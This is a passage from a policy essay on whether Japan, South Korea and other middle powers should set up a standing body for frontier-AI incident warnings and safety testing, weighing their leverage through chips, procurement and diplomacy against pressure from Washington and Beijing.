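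Schwab and colleagues point out that countries can close many of the gaps alone, before any international agreement. Japan, for example, could give its institute's findings legal consequences now, which no foreign partner could do for it. A standing body would be a poor substitute for domestic law, but countries would still need to work together to compare incident reports across borders.

The American presidency of the G7 in 2027 will be a fair test of whether a new body is needed. If the G7 creates its high-level group and includes South Korea, and the network publishes a rule for urgent notices, a new body would add little beyond including Taiwan. If neither happens, and a mock warning sent through the existing channels goes unanswered over a weekend, the need for a new body will be hard to dispute.

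### What these states have to offer

The United States has reasons to keep middle powers on its side. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes them as increasingly crucial partners, consumers and suppliers, and says the American chance to shape how AI spreads is narrow and probably shrinking. It is less clear how much middle powers could ask for in return.

Chips and memory look like the middle powers' strongest asset, but a threat to withhold them would be too costly to be credible in a dispute over only a late warning. American companies depend on Taiwan's processors, South Korea's memory, and Japanese and European materials and production equipment. Brookings warns against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls it "economically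 suicidal". A country that withheld chips would immediately lose export earnings and might soon lose access to American technology. Japan's Noetra, a government-selected project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

Suppliers could attach conditions instead of making threats. In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Ariga (2026) proposes that Pax Silica's members agree on minimum AI requirements for auditability, testing, red-teaming, documentation and incident reporting. Companies would have to meet these requirements to qualify for government contracts, and members could also require them for access to shared computing, supply chains and joint projects.

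Ariga is writing about military AI and would work through the American-led group, so Washington would have to agree. That will be difficult because the US defence strategy Ariga describes calls for the armed forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of public release, and treats slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Long tests would make that deadline harder to meet. Incident reporting would not delay deployment, so it is probably the requirement most likely to remain after negotiations.

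Advocates put more weight on markets. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which brings governments and developers together, expects frontier companies to accept common standards in order to reach billions of users in South Korea, the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and elsewhere (*Korea’s role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI*). Franklin (2026) would make rules on transparency and incident reporting mandatory for every developer operating in these markets.

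Companies want these customers, but a company could respond by withholding its best model, and local banks and ministries would be the first to lose it. A company might not even need to withhold the model. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply full safety documents only where the law requires them. They also cite the reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so separate versions for each market would cost too much. Market power is weakest against open-weight models, because their users do not need to buy anything from the developer.

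Governments have more control over their own purchases. Public authorities in the EU alone spend about €2 trillion a year, or 13.6% of GDP. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea each commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories for a set period, and open their tenders to each other's suppliers. The scheme would start with critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics. Companies could borrow against the guaranteed revenue, and early customers would provide operating data to improve the products. The proposal is an industrial policy meant to create alternatives to American and Chinese suppliers. Brookings does not present it as a way to manage advanced AI risk.

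Governments could use the same method to obtain safety information. If they all required the same test evidence and incident reports in AI contracts, a developer could prepare these once and use them to sell to every government. Schwab and colleagues distinguish such requirements from rules that favour domestic suppliers, and found no rules favouring domestic suppliers in the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed. Leicht writes that large parts of Europe and East Asia already have such preferences, and fears that they will cut countries off from the best technology. The two accounts may cover different documents, since the survey was about risk and not industrial policy. Evidence requirements that treat all suppliers alike would also fit more easily than domestic preferences with the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, to which Japan, South Korea and Taiwan belong.

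Skill in testing AI systems could in theory bring more influence. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), outsiders will remain unable to see how AI systems work, so authority will shift to the people who run audits and certification. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims, a technically able middle power could broker between them. But there is no public sign that either has asked Japan or South Korea to play this role, and Beijing has little reason to trust a close American ally. Britain, with its early access to models, now has more of this influence than Japan and South Korea, which can mainly offer tests in their own languages.

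South Korea's diplomatic standing is central to Miailhe's case. Miailhe argues that middle powers can bring countries together without seeming to seek dominance, and cites South Korea's 2025 APEC summit. Groups of APEC economies could agree on shared safety tests and incident reporting. Countries could also coordinate through the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts. In Miailhe's view, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training failed because it demanded restraint without any mechanism for coordinating it.

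That is a sound argument for building machinery, but it does not show that a good host can supply it. South Korea and the Netherlands have led a series of summits on responsible military AI. Ariga reports that more than 60 states endorsed the results in 2023 and 2024, but only 35 of the 85 attending did so in 2026, and the United States and China were not among them. Ariga thinks some states hesitated because they were unsure of their future relations with one of those two countries.

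Leicht has suggested that middle powers offer sites for data centres. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht said developers would probably like to spread their computing across more countries but cannot wait four years for a building. A government that could deliver a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years could ask for equal access to models in return. The research group Forethought also urges middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies.

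Governments could probably use these assets to obtain a confidential notice, a place for a hospital on an early-access list, or permission to share a test result, but they are unlikely to change how a company trains its next model. They can find out by negotiating. If a developer granted several governments together a clause it had refused each separately, that would be evidence for pooling their influence, but pooling would add nothing if each could get the same terms alone.

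### Leicht's critique and the survey's reply

Leicht mainly objects that AI safety advocates want middle powers to restrain development in the United States and China, which middle powers cannot do. The EU's AI Act is the leading attempt, and the EU has delayed enforcing it several times. A developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US government to intervene. Leicht thinks foreign regulation worked best when mid-level officials negotiated it and politicians were not paying attention, and AI is now much too prominent for that.

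Leicht also thinks these efforts do harm. They let American opponents portray safety measures as a European import, and they make advocates at home look willing to use scarce national influence for a global mission. The same people and money could help middle powers protect themselves. Criminals will target their rich populations, and their governments may be slow to prepare. Leicht therefore favours technologies that defend against misuse and policies to address AI's economic effects. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

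This critique is a serious problem for some tasks a standing body might take on. A body that tried to make American companies meet agreed thresholds before releasing a model would probably fail for the reasons Leicht gives. But screening DNA orders, warning power companies and getting defenders early access are all forms of the resilience Leicht recommends, and neighbours can do them better together. The critique is therefore more useful for choosing the body's tasks than for deciding whether to have one.

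Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have mostly taken Leicht's advice already. The great majority of the provisions they found concern buying, deploying and using AI, and they see this as a different design, not a failed attempt to regulate developers. They think the next step is to attach consequences to the tests that national institutes already run.

The reply narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because a count of legal provisions cannot show whether any of them influenced a developer. South Korea's law may provide better evidence once its grace period ends. Leicht is too pessimistic if a foreign developer then strengthens a safeguard on the science ministry's orders, but right if the developer ignores the order and pays the small fine, or if Washington gets Seoul to withdraw the order.

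### Whether permanence would help

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, expects that if a coalition threatened American interests, the United States would break it up by making offers to one member at a time, such as data-centre investment or an exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join such a coalition, because they need American security guarantees.

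The coalition in that essay would build its own frontier model for roughly $500 billion over four years. A small office that circulates warnings would be much less provocative. But a member might still agree to withhold test results in exchange for early access to a model. Leicht's remedy is for members to commit most of their resources at the start, in a form they cannot take back if they defect. A small body could collect several years' contributions in advance and require members to give long notice before leaving.

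Permanence alone does not make a body effective. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project for shared data and cloud services. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, a balance sheet and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product for which a single party was responsible. After years of work it had produced no competitor to the big American cloud companies, even though it would probably have met most of the criteria for a standing body. A new AI body should therefore start with a few products that a named person must deliver by a certain date, such as a working contact list and a joint report on each major open-weight model.

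A permanent office would also be a lasting target for spies. If it leaked an exploit, it could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, and developers would probably stop cooperating. Ad hoc cooperation also leaks, because without agreed rules, officials in an emergency share what they know by telephone or messaging app, sometimes with people nobody has vetted. An office that held the full records of every test might well be worse than no office, so those records should stay at the institutes that ran the tests.

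The next sudden restriction or dangerous release will provide some evidence on whether a standing body would help. If Japan, South Korea and Taiwan get a reliable answer within a day through their existing contacts, a standing body would add little. If Canada and Britain, which have a regular partnership, learn much sooner than Japan and South Korea, that would be some evidence for a standing body, although British and Canadian intelligence ties with Washington could also explain the difference.

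### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

The State Department has drafted a letter against "duplicative initiatives", so Brookings advises allies to present any collective effort of their own as strengthening the supply chains they share with the United States. It also recommends that they prepare for retaliation by diversifying suppliers, stockpiling chips, and using software that can move between cloud services. But it argues that if allies gave up every independent initiative that might look anti-American, they would be left with Washington's priorities and no strategy of their own.

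A body for AI warnings should be easier to defend in Washington than the industrial coalition Brookings has in mind, because it would take no sales from American companies. It could start with something the US government also wants, such as tests of Chinese open-weight models. If Washington objected even to that, the members would learn that American displeasure is a much bigger obstacle than they had assumed.

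Beijing would like that starting point less. Chinese officials could describe a group that mainly tested Chinese models as an attempt at containment, and respond with trade measures like those China has already used against Japan and South Korea. Members could weaken that charge by also testing American open-weight models in the same way and publishing the results. They cannot eliminate the risk of retaliation, especially if Taiwan takes part, so Japan and South Korea should agree beforehand on how to support each other if China punishes only one of them.

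Franklin is more hopeful about China, arguing that the rift between Washington and its allies gives middle powers more credibility in Beijing. A Chinese AI safety association has also been looking for foreign contacts since February 2025. The argument is more plausible for the European governments Franklin mainly has in mind than for Japan, which is in a dispute with Beijing over Taiwan. Franklin also admits to a major worry that agreement with China would achieve little if the United States pressed ahead with less concern for safety.

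### Industrial aims in Tokyo and Seoul

Domestic priorities may be a bigger obstacle than foreign pressure. A government that has put money and prestige into a national model will be reluctant to announce that the model helps hackers. Noetra has investment from 44 companies and organisations, and plans a large model around fiscal 2028 and a model for robots around 2030. South Korea produced eight of the world's notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to the South Korean science ministry.

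If South Korea's project reached the frontier, South Korea would have a developer of its own to protect. It would also be the only member able to inspect a frontier developer under its own law. The members should agree in advance to test each other's models by the same rules as models from outside the group.

Commercial and safety interests overlap in some markets. Brookings thinks middle powers have the best chance of selling industrial AI to hospitals, grid operators, railways and other customers that care more about security and reliability than price. Japanese and South Korean exporters would benefit if buyers abroad accepted their test reports. They have much less to gain from work on the risks of biological weapons or loss of control, so governments would have to pay for it. Their budgets will show how much they value that work, and Japan's plan to double its AI Safety Institute's staff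 is an early indication, provided that it hires the people.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules on frontier AI are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to let an international agreement constrain its companies, and China cannot accept outside inspection of its models' weights and training. Private companies hold most of the information regulators would need. Middle powers worry that strict rules would cut off their access to the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. The Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety rules in this way, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks.

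But a crisis does not guarantee useful institutions. The financial crisis hurt the major powers alike, people understood what had gone wrong, and there were already institutions with the expertise and authority to act. COVID-19 did far more damage but left few lasting international institutions. Governments disputed its origin, experts became political targets, and the World Health Organization was already weak. An AI crisis could easily have the same result. Within days of the June withdrawal there were two accounts of its cause, and some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

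The argument is much stronger against global rules than against a small standing body. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow fields, and governments set up the International Network without waiting for a catastrophe. Their examples also support starting early, because past crises mostly strengthened existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, for example, grew out of a forum that the G7 created in 1999.

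They recommend drafting agreements beforehand. Negotiators had a text for phasing down HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, years before governments agreed to it in Kigali in 2016. An AI draft should fix the main obligations but be divided into parts, so that governments could adopt the part on cyber attacks without waiting for the part on biology. It should also rely on existing authorities for enforcement. Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei should first settle the clause naming Taiwan's participating agency, because it would probably be the hardest for them to write in an emergency.

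Governments would also need to agree on what counts as an emergency. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose criteria for identifying incidents that need cross-border coordination to contain the harm. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare domestic powers to demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and activate international contacts, with courts and the public able to scrutinise their use. They would also give safety institutes, most of which now only research and advise, a formal role in crises, and have officials rehearse with scenario exercises. Without such powers, a safety institute in Seoul could receive an accurate warning from Tokyo and find that no one in its government had the authority to act on it.

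The AI summit that Japan wants to host could show whether governments need a crisis before they make binding commitments. If even five or six of them signed an agreement there requiring them to notify each other, at least that much would be possible without a crisis. If they signed only another declaration, officials could still finish the draft and keep it ready.
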